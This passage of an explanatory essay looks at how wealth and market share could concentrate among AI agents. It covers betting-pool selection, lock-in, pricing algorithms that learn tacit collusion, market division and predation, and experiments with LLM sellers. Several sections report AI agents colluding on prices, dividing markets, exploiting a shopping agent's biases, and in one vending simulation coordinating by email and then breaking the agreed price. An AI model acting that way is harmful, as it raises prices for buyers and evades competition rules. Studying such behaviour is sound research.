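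Wealth can concentrate because traders willingly give up wealth in futures they consider impossible. Someone who is sure that a coin is fair thinks it can't come up heads 55% of the time forever, and will sell any claim on that future for almost nothing. If the coin does have a 55% chance of heads, the buyer of those claims ends up with all the wealth.

An agent that eventually learns the odds may still lose out to a rival who knew them from the start. If the agent begins with no idea of the odds of a two-outcome event and learns them from experience, its log wealth falls behind the rival's by about half the logarithm of the number of rounds. This follows from a learning rate that Easley and colleagues cite. After a million rounds, the gap is about 7 nats, or a factor of 1,000 in wealth, even though the learner's bets have long been almost perfect. The learner's share of wealth tends to zero,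 but far more slowly than that of an agent that never learns.

### When market selection fails

Saving can outweigh skill. In the example with a gap of 0.005 nats per bet, suppose the better predictor's principal withdraws 1% of the agent's wealth after every bet, while the other principal withdraws nothing. The withdrawals lower the better predictor's growth rate by 0.010 nats per bet, twice its advantage from prediction, so the worse predictor ends up with nearly all the money in the pool. The better predictor's principal may still be content with the steady income.

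*Dreamtime Finance*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, applies this logic to whole economies. It predicts that funds that reinvest most of their gains and bet roughly by the Kelly rule will come to dominate financial prices, unless the world coordinates to block them. AI agents could run such funds, but whether they do depends on how long their principals are willing to leave the money in.

Withdrawals can also lead to ruin. Blume and Easley describe a model by Dutta and Radner in which a firm maximises the expected value of its dividends. Such a firm never keeps more than a certain amount in reserve, so a long enough run of losses eventually bankrupts it. Firms that maximise expected profit are therefore not the most likely to survive.

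Accurate traders can also lose out when markets are incomplete. If some traders are too optimistic about an asset and push up its price, accurate traders may reasonably decide to spend more now and invest less, and their lower saving can then drive them out. Most markets that AI agents use are very incomplete. For example, a shopping agent that correctly expects a shop to close next month can avoid buying there, but usually can't bet on the closure.

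Prices can also reveal what a skilled trader knows. If they reveal everything, as in a model by Grossman and Stiglitz, better information brings no advantage. Blume and Easley credit Sciubba with the result that when traders must pay for information, those who don't buy it can survive alongside those who do.

The most profitable way to run a firm also depends on what its rivals do. Blume and Easley found that this can keep the market from settling down, and that inefficient firms can even drive out efficient ones. This problem doesn't arise in the betting pool, because its odds affect everyone equally.

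### Increasing returns and lock-in

A product can also win because it has more users. With increasing returns, each new user makes the product more valuable to the next one. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauges, since a railway benefits from having the same gauge as the railways it connects to.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed how chance can decide which of two competing technologies, A or B, wins. Users arrive one at a time, in random order. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but all of them also care how many people already use each technology.

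Suppose A and B are platforms for AI agents, each user's favourite is worth $21 more to that user, and every existing user of a platform adds $2 to its value. Once A is 11 users ahead, its size is worth an extra $22, so every new user chooses A, even those who would otherwise prefer B. Arthur calls this lock-in. On average, one platform reaches an 11-user lead after 121 arrivals. An early lead of five users raises a platform's chance of winning from 50% to 73%.

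Without increasing returns, the two platforms would approach equal shares. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online restatement of the model, gives this result both for constant returns, where the number of users doesn't affect a platform's appeal to newcomers, and for diminishing returns, where that appeal falls as users join.

The winning technology can be the worse one. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the work, describes a case in which everyone has the same preferences. Technology A is better at first, so the first user chooses it, which makes it more attractive to the second, and so on. Technology B might have become much better with the same number of users, but it never gets any. Once A is far ahead, a small subsidy for B will not help, because the subsidy would have to close the whole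 gap.

In Arthur's model, users never switch technologies, and nobody owns the technologies or sets prices for them. A company with a losing platform could pay people to join it, and agents that can easily move between platforms would weaken the lock-in. The model also describes concentration among platforms, and wealth may still be spread evenly among the people who use them.

### The argument that money buys better agents

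Skill and wealth are separate in the betting pool, but an agent's principal can buy skill. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn of a loop in which rich people and companies buy more capable agents, which earn them more money. They expect such agents to be better at finding regulatory loopholes, monopolising digital resources and exploiting information that others lack. Because agents can negotiate far more often than people, small advantages per deal could also add up faster.

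Anthropic's *Project Deal* supports the first half of the loop. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that for a week in December 2025, Claude agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees, each with a $100 budget. Anthropic secretly varied which model represented whom. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that sellers with the stronger model earned $2.68 more per item and buyers with it paid $2.45 less. Each difference is more than a tenth of the average deal price of about $22. Employees with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage, which suggests that people in their position might not think to upgrade.

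Whether a gain leads to further gains depends on what the principal can do with it. An extra $2.68 per item gives someone who sells ten items a year $26.80, which does not pay for much. The same difference would bring a company selling 100,000 items $268,000. Siemroth (2014), in *Why prediction markets work*, similarly argues that traders with more to invest have stronger reasons to acquire information, so they tend to forecast better.

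Suppose a better model costs $50 a month and raises an agent's monthly return from 1% to 2%. The extra return exceeds the cost only if the agent manages more than $5,000. A principal with $10,000 buys the model immediately, while one with $1,000 needs 162 months to grow large enough. By then the larger principal's wealth has grown from 10 times the smaller's to about 37 times. The ratio keeps rising after both have the model, because $50 is a larger share of the smaller principal's wealth, and levels off at about 74.

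The gap stops widening in this example because there is no better model left to buy. It could keep widening if a better model were always available at a higher price. Sharp and colleagues describe a "pay-to-perform" dynamic, in which premium tiers often bring better reasoning or faster responses.

Sharp and colleagues' counter-argument that cheaper agents could help startups compete also applies to this example. If the better model costs $5 a month instead of $50, both principals buy it at once, and the long-run ratio is 13 instead of 74. Sharp and colleagues add that better models may bring diminishing gains on many tasks, so a cheap agent may be good enough. Agents that compare prices for consumers could also limit what dominant sellers can charge.

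The argument that a good-enough agent suffices is convincing for tasks with a fixed standard, such as filling in a form correctly, but less so for direct contests. In the betting pool, relative wealth depends only on the difference in information, so an excellent agent still loses ground to a slightly better one. In a negotiation, an agent's result depends partly on how good the other side's agent is. Tomašev and colleagues suggest auctions in which all users start with equal budgets, but acknowledge that better agents may bid more effectively.

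### Would equally good agents still consolidate?

*If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that wealth would concentrate even if everyone had the same powerful AI. In its scenario, all investors tell their agents to earn the highest possible return. Some agents get ahead early, enter markets that require enormous capital, such as chip manufacturing, and reinvest their profits in the next best market. Human-run companies become clumsy as they grow, but agents can copy themselves, so according to the essay their growth doesn't have to stop at any size. Eventually a single conglomerate may own everything worth owning.

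Equal percentage returns leave everyone's share of wealth unchanged, so equal skill alone does not concentrate wealth. Returns have to differ, and the essay attributes the differences to luck, risk and scale.

Early luck alone changes wealth shares only once. If one agent doubles its money in the first week and all agents earn the same rate of return afterwards, it keeps its larger share, but that share does not grow. Repeated luck does concentrate wealth, as in proportional random growth, but only if agents make different bets. The essay also says that smart agents reach similar conclusions. If they all buy the same assets in the same proportions, they earn the same returns and their shares don't change.

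Differences in risk support the argument better. Suppose cautious agents earn 3% every round, while risk-takers gain 60% or lose 40% with equal probability. After 100 rounds, a cautious agent has 19 times its starting money and the median risk-taker has lost 87%, but the luckiest of 1,000 risk-takers will typically have several hundred thousand times its starting money. A few risk-takers then hold most of the wealth, although no agent predicts better than any other. If the rounds continued indefinitely, nearly all the risk-takers, including the early winners, would eventually fall behind the cautious agents.

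Scale advantages would also be enough to concentrate wealth, since they give larger agents higher returns. The essay's example of chip factories is plausible, but it shows concentration of companies rather than of ownership. If a conglomerate sells shares to the public, someone with $100 can invest and from then on earn the same percentage return as its largest owner. The early owners keep their earlier gains. For wealth to keep concentrating, large investors need access to investments that small ones cannot buy, such as private companies.

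The essay describes the large agent moving to the next best market after it has filled the best one. Its returns therefore fall as it grows, unless size brings new advantages in the next market.

### Forces that limit concentration

Diminishing returns help small agents catch up if returns fall faster for large ones. Suppose an agent with $100 earns $10 a year and one with $10,000 earns $100, so that profit is proportional to the square root of wealth. The smaller agent's wealth grows by 10% that year and the larger agent's by 1%. If profit keeps following the square-root rule, the ratio of their wealth falls from 100 to about 13 in 50 years.

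Large traders do face such a disadvantage when their own orders move prices against them. They may also have little use for small opportunities. A price difference worth $50 a day matters to someone with $1,000, but hardly to someone with $1 million. Large bettors in the betting pool face no such disadvantage, because everyone gets the same odds. The leader's profits shrink once it owns most of the pot, since there is little left to win, but its rivals' shares keep shrinking.

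Crowding limits how fast a successful strategy can compound. If a price difference between two exchanges is worth $1,000 a day, an agent that exploits it with $10,000 earns 10% a day. With $1 million it would earn 0.1% a day, and with nine equal rivals each agent would get about $100 a day. Agents that run on the same model may be especially likely to discover the same strategies. But if the fastest agent takes all the profit, adding rivals can create more losers without reducing the winner's gains.

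Imitation stops a gap from widening but does not close it. If the agent with the faulty sensor gets a perfect one after 10 rounds of the coin example, both agents' wealth then grows equally fast, so it stays behind by a factor of about 26 instead of ending up behind by a factor of 440,000. Agents can also learn from prices without copying anyone directly. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* extends the models of Sandroni and of Blume and Easley to traders whose beliefs partly follow the market consensus. In the standard models the market selects the most accurate trader, but in the extended one traders with opposite biases can sometimes survive together.

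Newcomers who bring money and comparable skill reduce the leader's share, but those who bring only money may supply the leader's profits. Even then, steady turnover of participants can prevent complete concentration. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), people with different beliefs trade, and death removes them regardless of their wealth or how well they predict. The model produces some very large fortunes, but no one owns everything.

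A change in the world can also end a leader's advantage. Easley and colleagues show that a standard Bayesian learner, which updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, can do very badly after even one lasting change in the odds. If it is choosing between two similar models of the world and has spent 10,000 rounds becoming certain of the first, it may need roughly 10,000 more to accept the second. Meanwhile, it loses money to rivals that adapt faster. The researchers propose a correction that keeps the weight on each model from getting too close to zero. A leader that used it would recover much sooner and so be harder to displace.

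## Simulations of pricing algorithms: collusion, market division and predation

Tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication, moves money from buyers to sellers but need not change the sellers' market shares or make the market more concentrated. If two sellers each keep half the sales, the HHI is 5,000 whether they compete or both charge far more.

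Simulations have also produced two outcomes that do change market shares. In market division, each seller leaves some products to its rival, so each product has only one seller, even though the firms may be the same size overall. In predation, a seller keeps its prices low until a rival leaves the market. The software in these simulations had profit as its only goal, with no instructions to collude or drive out rivals.

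### How a pricing program learns to keep prices high

Most later work on the subject starts from a simulation of two competing sellers in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). A separate program set each seller's price using Q-learning, a simple method for learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward.

Each program keeps a table with one entry for every combination of a situation and a price. The situation is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations, and so 3,375 entries. Each entry estimates the present and future profit from charging that price in that situation. After every period, the program updates the entry it has just used:

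$$Q_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,[\,\pi + \delta\,Q_{\text{best next}}\,]$$

Here π is the profit just earned, and $Q_{\text{best next}}$ is the highest entry for the next situation. The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ is the weight on future profit. Suppose α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. If an entry is 6.00, the profit is 0.30 and the best next entry is 6.20, the entry rises to about 6.03.

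At first the programs choose prices almost entirely at random, but over time they increasingly pick the price with the highest entry.

Each unit costs a seller 1 to supply. At the competitive price of about 1.47, neither seller could earn more in that period by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92. Calvano and colleagues measured how far the sellers' average profit had moved from the competitive level $\pi^N$ towards the monopoly level $\pi^M$:

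$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

This profit gain is 0% under competition and 100% under perfect collusion. It averaged between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning settings. In the setting the researchers examined most closely, it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

High prices could also come from programs that had learned badly. To test this, the researchers forced one of the trained programs to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program typically responded by cutting its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced price cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and in the 1.78 example the seller that made it lost 3–4% of its long-run profit.

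Programs that had no memory of past prices, or that put little weight on future profit, priced close to the competitive level. This is good evidence that retaliation against price cuts kept prices high, because a program without memory cannot retaliate and the threat of retaliation does not deter a program that ignores future profit.

The effect on market shares was small. In 37% of sessions, the two programs settled on constant but different prices. Under the simulation's demand formula, a price gap of 0.08 gives the cheaper seller about 58% of sales, which raises the HHI only to about 5,126.

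Collusion can increase the weaker seller's share of profit. In one test, one seller had half its rival's costs. The low-cost seller would earn about 79% of the two firms' combined profit under competition, but it earned about 74% with the trained programs, because high prices helped the less efficient seller proportionally more. Concentration can still rise if we count buyers as well as sellers, since many buyers are paying extra to two firms.

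### The dispute over which algorithms collude

These results may reflect Q-learning rather than pricing software in general. Q-learning is slow because it updates only one entry at a time. With one typical choice of settings, the programs needed an average of 850,000 periods before their strategies stopped changing. At one price change per hour, that would take 97 years.

Calvano and colleagues point out that profits start to rise long before strategies settle, and that firms could train their software in a simulated market first. But the programs had mostly learned strategies specific to the opponent they trained with. When trained programs faced new opponents, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. Unstable markets also made collusion harder. When one seller entered and left at random, the gain dropped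 below 60%.

More advanced algorithms seem to collude less. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compared Q-learning with methods that replace its table of values with a neural network. These methods generally settled on prices closer to the competitive level than Q-learning did. Prices above that level were even less likely when the two sellers used different methods.

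The experiments also show that differences in software can make profits unequal. Among Q-learning programs, those with higher learning rates consistently earned more. The neural-network methods soon earned more than the trained Q-learning programs they competed against.

Deng and colleagues also report earlier criticisms of the simulations. Abada and colleagues argued that a key reason for the high prices in the 2020 study was that the programs had experimented too little. Asker and colleagues found that prices depend heavily on how the software learns, and can be more competitive if the software takes rivals' behaviour into account.

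Theory shows why such details matter. *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) studies programs that choose between a high and a low price and receive only their own profits as feedback. They have no information about the rival's price or even the rival's existence.

Suppose two sellers each earn 0.6 if both prices are high and 0.3 if both are low. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 1 and the other earns nothing. If the rival charges the high price half the time, whatever the first seller does, the first seller earns an average of 0.30 with the high price and 0.65 with the low one, so it learns to charge the low price.

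But if both programs always choose the same price, each only ever records a profit of 0.6 for the high price and 0.3 for the low price, so each rates the high price as better. Two identical programs that never choose at random will always choose the same price, because they start out the same and receive the same profits.

Douglas and colleagues proved that such a pair always ends up at the high price. Programs that keep choosing at random with some fixed probability never end up there in the long run, while programs whose randomness fades over time sometimes do. Small differences between otherwise deterministic programs may not be enough to prevent the high price. These programs can reach the high price even though they cannot react to a rival's price cut, so hiding competitors' prices from pricing software does not guarantee competition.

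Firms choose their own pricing software, and their incentives could make collusion either less or more likely. A firm whose rival uses Q-learning could earn more by using a neural-network method, and if both firms switched, prices would probably fall. But programs that permanently price at random, which are certain not to collude, cost a firm money, so firms have a reason to avoid them.

### LLMs as price-setters

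LLMs do not need hundreds of thousands of practice rounds, because they have already learned a good deal about pricing in training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) used the same kind of simulated market as Calvano and colleagues, but had GPT-4 set both sellers' prices for 300 periods. Each agent was given up to 100 periods of both sellers' prices, along with its own sales and profits, and wrote plans for its next turn. The agents could not message each other.

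The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit. In one version of the instructions they repeated the importance of profit, and in the other they mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales volume. They ran each version 21 times, and both led to prices above the competitive level.

With the version that mentioned undercutting, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, and profits were about 55% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level on Calvano and colleagues' measure. The version that stressed only profit led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits.

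Newer models still set high prices, though perhaps to a lesser degree. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using the instruction that stressed only profit, and found an average price of 1.79. Profits were about 43% of the way to the monopoly level on average, although the median was 60%. In follow-up work, they also found high prices, to varying degrees, with models from Anthropic and Google.

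The agents' written plans partly explain their pricing. The researchers rewound the GPT-4 simulations and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, such as a warning against drastic price drops. Prices in the next period were 0.039 higher on average. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by almost the same amount.

This shows that the plans affect prices, but the effect is small compared with the gap of about 0.22 between the competitive price and the lower of the two GPT-4 averages. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, but nearly all of those were about avoiding one.

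The evidence that LLM agents punish price cuts is weaker than for Q-learning agents. When the instruction stressed profit, a competitor's price that was 1.00 lower was associated with an agent's price only about 0.10 lower in the next period. With the other instruction, the difference was about 0.02. These are correlations from ordinary play, whereas the Q-learning study forced price cuts.

When the two sellers received different instructions, the agent whose instructions mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more. A cheaper seller of an equally good product also sells more in this market, so one sentence in a prompt can shift sales from one firm to the other. The less successful firm then has a reason to copy its rival's instruction. If it does, both firms charge less and earn less than if both had used the instruction that stressed profit.

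The wording of the instructions also mattered in simulated auctions where two agents bid for an item worth the same to both. When the agents were told that lower bids mean higher profits, their average profit was 11.5% of the item's value, compared with 0.6% when they were told that higher bids win more often. Both bidders in each auction had the same instructions, so the wording mainly affected how much the auctioneer received.

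### LLM firms that divide products between them

Sellers with more than one product can avoid competition by specialising. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two LLM agents run firms that could both make the same two products. Each round, the agents chose how much of each product to make, and each product's price was 100 minus half its total quantity. In the main version, each firm could make one product for 40 per unit and the other for 50, and the cheaper product was different for each firm.

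The agents had to maximise profit over 50 rounds, without knowing how many rounds there would be. They saw results from the previous 15 rounds and could write notes to themselves, but could not communicate with each other. In a representative run with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up as the only seller of one product. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay, was about 27% lower than under competition.

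The demand and costs in this simulation make it possible to compare market division with other outcomes. The table shows what theory predicts for each:

| Outcome | HHI for each product | HHI for both products combined | Consumer surplus | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 5,372 | 5,000 | 2,689 | 2,889 |
| Collusion with equal shares of each product | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,513 | 3,025 |
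| Market division | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| Only one firm left | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,525 | 3,050 |

The first three outcomes look the same in the firms' total sales. Sales of each product reveal market division but not collusion. Equal-share collusion even has a slightly lower HHI than competition, because under competition the lower-cost firm has about 64% of a product's sales.

One principal gets all the profit only when the other principal's firm exits, but buyers then fare about as badly as under equal-share collusion. Market division hurts buyers less than either outcome because the firm with the lower production cost makes each product.

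Firms never returned to a product they had given up. Making some of the rival's product again would have raised a firm's profit by about 11% in the first round, according to the simulation's formulas. Lin and colleagues interpret the agents' restraint as an implicit understanding that the rival would retaliate. That is plausible, but the agents may also have just kept doing what was working. Forcing one firm to make the rival's product again, as Calvano and colleagues forced a price cut, would be a better test.

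Some of the specialisation is efficient, since each firm is better at making one of the products. But a run with costs of 49 and 50 also ended in market division, and efficiency can hardly explain complete division when costs are almost equal. Lin and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, each paired with itself. Many divided the products, but only a few limited output enough to hurt buyers.

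In a replication, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) found severe collusion in half of its 90 runs without any rules against it, including runs in which the two firms used different models. It also tested two remedies. A written ban on collusion in the agents' instructions brought no reliable improvement, but a public set of rules with penalties reduced severe collusion to 5.6% of runs. Software monitored market outcomes for signs of collusion and applied the penalties automatically, without directly changing the agents' decisions.

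The comparison suggests that agents respond to consequences more than to prohibitions. But the monitoring software had access to every market outcome and could impose penalties during the game. Real authorities usually have less information and take much longer to act.

Buyers can also lose while low-quality sellers gain. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated a platform and six sellers that learned to exploit the biases of an AI shopping agent, such as its preference for products near the top of a list. Consumer surplus fell by 37%, and the lowest-quality seller's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%, slightly more than the one-sixth it would get if sales were split equally. The shopping agent was a formula based on measured LLM biases, not an LLM.

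### Algorithms that drive rivals out

Predation requires a market in which low prices now bring an advantage later. The economist Reinhard Selten modelled such a market in 1965. His customers move gradually to cheaper sellers instead of switching all at once, which is called demand inertia. *Algorithmic Predation* (Pieroth, Petersen and Bichler, 2025) adds to this model the possibility that firms leave the market permanently.

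Their simulations have three firms and four rounds. A firm with demand level *D* and price *p* sells *D* − *p* units. Its demand level then changes depending on how its price compares with the average price $\bar{p}$:

$$D_{\text{next}} = D + \bar{p} - p$$

All firms start with a demand level of 1. A firm whose demand level falls below its cost per unit can no longer make a profit at any price, so it exits, and its customers go to the remaining firms.

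Suppose one firm has a cost of 0.51 and the other two have costs of 0.80. If the low-cost firm charges 0.52 and its rivals charge 0.85, the average price is 0.74. Each rival's demand level falls by 0.11 per round, to 0.89 and then 0.78, which is below its cost, so both rivals exit after two rounds. Even if they had charged 0.80 and made no profit, they would have lasted only one more round.

The low-cost firm sacrifices first-round earnings to achieve this. It earns about 0.005 in that round, when the best price for that round alone would have earned it 0.060. The sacrifice is profitable only if the firm earns enough extra after its rivals have gone.

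The researchers used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network sets each firm's prices and adjusts through trial and error to earn more. Each training run had 20 million simulated games. They varied one firm's cost from 0.42 to 0.95 and kept the other two firms' costs at 0.80.

Training does not guarantee sensible strategies, so the researchers checked them afterwards. They held two firms' strategies fixed and searched a large set of alternatives for one that would earn the third firm more. When one firm had a large cost advantage, it could have raised its profit by at most about 5%. The strategies were therefore close to an equilibrium, in which no firm can gain by changing its strategy alone.

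Which firms stayed in the market depended on how much their costs differed. The low-cost firm drove out both rivals when its cost advantage was very large, but only one when the advantage was smaller. When costs were similar, all three firms stayed. When one firm had much higher costs than the other two, they drove it out. Whether firms could observe each other's demand made little difference.

When the low-cost firm had a cost of 0.51, it initially charged little more than that and drove out one rival by the third round. The two remaining firms then raised their prices. The surviving higher-cost firm gained customers, although it had the same costs as the firm that exited.

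Unlike collusion, predation raises concentration by driving firms out of the market. Three equal firms have an HHI of 3,333. Once one has left, the HHI is at least 5,000, and once two have left, it is 10,000. Exit is permanent in this model, so the market cannot become less concentrated by attracting new firms.

Pieroth and colleagues call pricing predatory if a firm gives up profit before a rival exits and more than recovers it afterwards. They measure this against the firm's profits in a version of the model where firms cannot exit. By this standard, predatory pricing appeared whenever a cost difference was large enough to force a firm out, even though the simulation did not allow prices below cost.

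In some cases, consumer surplus and total welfare (consumer surplus plus profits) were higher than in the version without exit. Buyers gained more from the early price cuts than they lost from the later increases, and the firms that left were usually the least efficient. The gains were largest where the cost advantage was only just big enough to force a firm out, because doing so then required the deepest price cuts.

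This result might be less favorable to buyers in practice because the simulated game is so short. The researchers limited it to four rounds because the work of checking the strategies grows exponentially with the number of rounds. If a rival leaves in the third round, buyers face higher prices for at most two rounds. In a market that lasts for years, higher prices could easily outweigh the early savings unless new firms can enter and bring prices down again.

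## Experiments with LLM agents as sellers and traders

LLM agents competing with their own money have produced almost complete concentration in one experiment, a moderate rise in inequality in another, and a slight fall in a third. The results differ partly because some models trade much better than others, and partly because of the rules of each simulated market, such as whether agents stake everything they have won so far and whether newcomers can replace those that go bankrupt.

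### A betting pool with unequal information

Qian tested the growth-gap formula for betting pools with copies of one model, Claude Opus 4.8. In each run, three copies bet against each other for 40 rounds. Three coin flips determined each round's outcome, so there were eight equally likely outcomes. All three agents saw a reading of the same coin, but one agent's sensor was always right, another's was wrong 10% of the time and the third's 25% of the time. Each agent also saw its own wealth and the previous round's odds before it divided its money among the outcomes.

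The agent with the perfect sensor ended with at least 99.9% of the money in all five runs. The agent with the 10% error rate came second in four runs, and in the fifth both weaker agents ended with nothing. This is roughly what the formula predicts for these sensors. Qian also compared the agents' growth rates with the information in the probabilities they stated. Across several arrangements of sensors, the gap in growth differed from the gap in information by at most 0.046 nats, within the limit of 0.05 that Qian had set in advance.

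Luck also led to unequal results for agents that should have done equally well. In another set of five runs, two of the three agents saw the same coin through perfect sensors. Qian predicted that they would finish about equal in at least four runs, but they did so in only two. In two others, their combined money was split 75 to 25 and 37.5 to 62.5 at the end. The last run had no valid result because in one round no agent had any money on the outcome that occurred.

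Qian's explanation is that the agents bet everything on a few outcomes, so one twin could lose everything in a single round if it happened to bet differently from the other. The recorded splits don't quite fit this, since neither twin ended at zero. But in this market, a twin that loses only part of its wealth still stays behind, because both twins' wealth grows at the same rate once they bet alike again.

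The result is strong evidence that LLM agents can behave as the theory of market selection predicts when its conditions are met, but much weaker evidence about ordinary markets. The pool was zero-sum, nobody could enter or withdraw money, and the best agent had perfect information about its coin in every round. All the agents ran on the same model, and Qian is an independent researcher working alone. Qian did publish the predictions before the runs and release all the model outputs.

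The first attempt at the experiment also shows that the effects of a software fault can easily be mistaken for economic effects. The software could read only 36% of the agents' bets, because many agents ran out of space before stating one. It replaced the rest with equal bets on every outcome, and these replacements drove the changes in wealth. Qian fixed the fault and ran the market again.

### Twenty shops run by twenty models

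Differences in ability can matter as much as differences in information. In *Market-Bench*, Zheng, Duan and colleagues (2026) had 20 different models run competing shops for six steps. Each shop started with 22,500 in cash and no stock. In each step, the shops bid for a supplier's limited stock, and the highest bidders paid what they had bid. The shops then set retail prices and wrote slogans. Software compared the slogans with hidden descriptions of the buyers to decide which shops each buyer would see, and each buyer chose the cheapest shop they saw.

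Across ten runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro made an average profit of 36,589 per run, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 26,104 and OpenAI's o3 with 13,368. The shops in tenth and eleventh place made 1,815 and 1,481, and the last-place shop lost 58. The two Gemini models together earned about 53% of all profit.

Wealth became less equal over the six steps. The Gini rose from 0.07 to 0.21 and the top-4 share from 23% to 33%, while the proportion of shops still active fell towards 40%. The HHI stayed between about 800 and 1,000, which is what ten to twelve equal shops would have. Zheng and colleagues describe this as an oligopoly with several winners rather than a monopoly.

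These figures probably understate how concentrated the business was. A shop that never trades still has its starting cash, so it counts as a sizeable participant in any measure of wealth. If only eight of the 20 shops made sales, the HHI for sales would be at least 1,250 and the top-4 share at least 50%, both higher than the reported figures. The HHI for average profits is about 1,730, equivalent to about six equal earners.

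Zheng and colleagues call the gap between shops self-reinforcing, because early success pays for later bids while early failure leaves a shop without revenue. Judging by the profits, though, skill seems to have mattered more than compounding. Gemini 2.5 Pro grew its funds from 22,500 to about 59,100 in six steps, a return of about 17.5% per step. The same return on its starting cash alone would have earned about 23,600. If profit was proportional to funds, reinvestment accounts for at most 36% of its total profit. Without reinvestment, it would still have earned about 14 times as much as a shop in the middle of the ranking.

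A lack of money also doesn't explain why the weaker shops did so little business. A shop pays only for stock it wins, so if it loses an auction, it can spend the same cash at the next one. The bottom ten shops ended with roughly the wealth they started with, but most of them kept failing to win stock. One model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, never submitted a valid bid in any run, so it never sold anything.

A shop's profit depended mainly on its skill at winning stock. The rank correlation between profit and the share of customer demand a shop could fill was 0.88, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The correlation between profit and how well a shop's slogans matched its buyers was only 0.16. Skill at winning stock did not depend much on a model's size. Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, earned almost as much as GPT-4o and over five times as much as the 300-billion-parameter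 version of ERNIE 4.5. This is some evidence against the idea that principals can succeed simply by paying for a larger model.

A cleaner test of compounding would put the same model in all 20 shops. Any lasting inequality would then come from luck and reinvestment. Rerunning the original market with every shop's cash reset after each step would remove reinvestment and leave skill and luck. Six steps are also too few to show the long-run outcome. Profit margins shrank as competition increased, and shops often changed rank, so the leaders' advantage might fade in a longer simulation.

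The AI safety company Andon Labs tested more recent models for longer, though in a smaller market. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines for a simulated year. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The models could email each other and started to coordinate prices, so the competition was not purely about skill. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it.

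### A town where inequality fell slightly

Agents can also live with large differences in wealth without those differences growing. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, simulated a district of Pokhara, a city in Nepal, in which 100 LLM agents worked, shopped and ran businesses. In the main runs, all of the agents used the same model, Qwen3.8-27B. The table shows how wealth was distributed after different lengths of time:

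| Simulated weeks | Runs | Gini | Share of the richest 10% | Rank correlation with starting wealth | Agents who moved to a different fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.672 | 58% | 0.964 | 21% |
| 12 | 4 | 0.654 | 54% | 0.832 | 45% |
| 26 | 1 | 0.643 | 51% | 0.752 | 46% |

The town's Gini is high mostly because the town started out very unequal, rather than because of drift. In the 26-week run, the Gini rose slightly during the first two weeks, fell to about 0.64 by week 10, and then levelled off.

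The agents' wealth ranking changed so slowly that it looked fixed after two weeks. After 26 weeks, 46% of the agents had moved to a different fifth of the wealth distribution, compared with the 80% expected if the ranking had been reshuffled at random. Only one run lasted 26 weeks, but all four 12-week runs had lower rank correlations than any of the two-week runs.

One likely reason that wealth didn't snowball is that the agents spent little of their money, and unspent money can't buy an advantage. Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents. Thirteen days later, the agents still had 96.7% of the money, whereas human households typically spend 20–50% of a windfall.

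When Regmi and colleagues raised the arrival rate of tourists twelvefold, business revenue grew to 4.6 times its previous level, but wages rose by only 3%, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The agents also changed almost none of their menu prices. The researchers conclude that the gains stayed with business owners, yet the Gini coefficient among agents was 0.671 at both arrival rates. This figure presumably covers the agents' own wallets and bank balances but not their business accounts.

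The choice of model affected inequality more than any other agent feature the researchers varied. Replacing Qwen with gpt-oss-20b raised the Gini coefficient by 5.8% and lowered median wealth by 23%, but 62% more agents moved to a richer or poorer fifth of the population. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on wealth, although with only six pairs of runs the test could have missed a small one.

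### Copies that replace bankrupt agents

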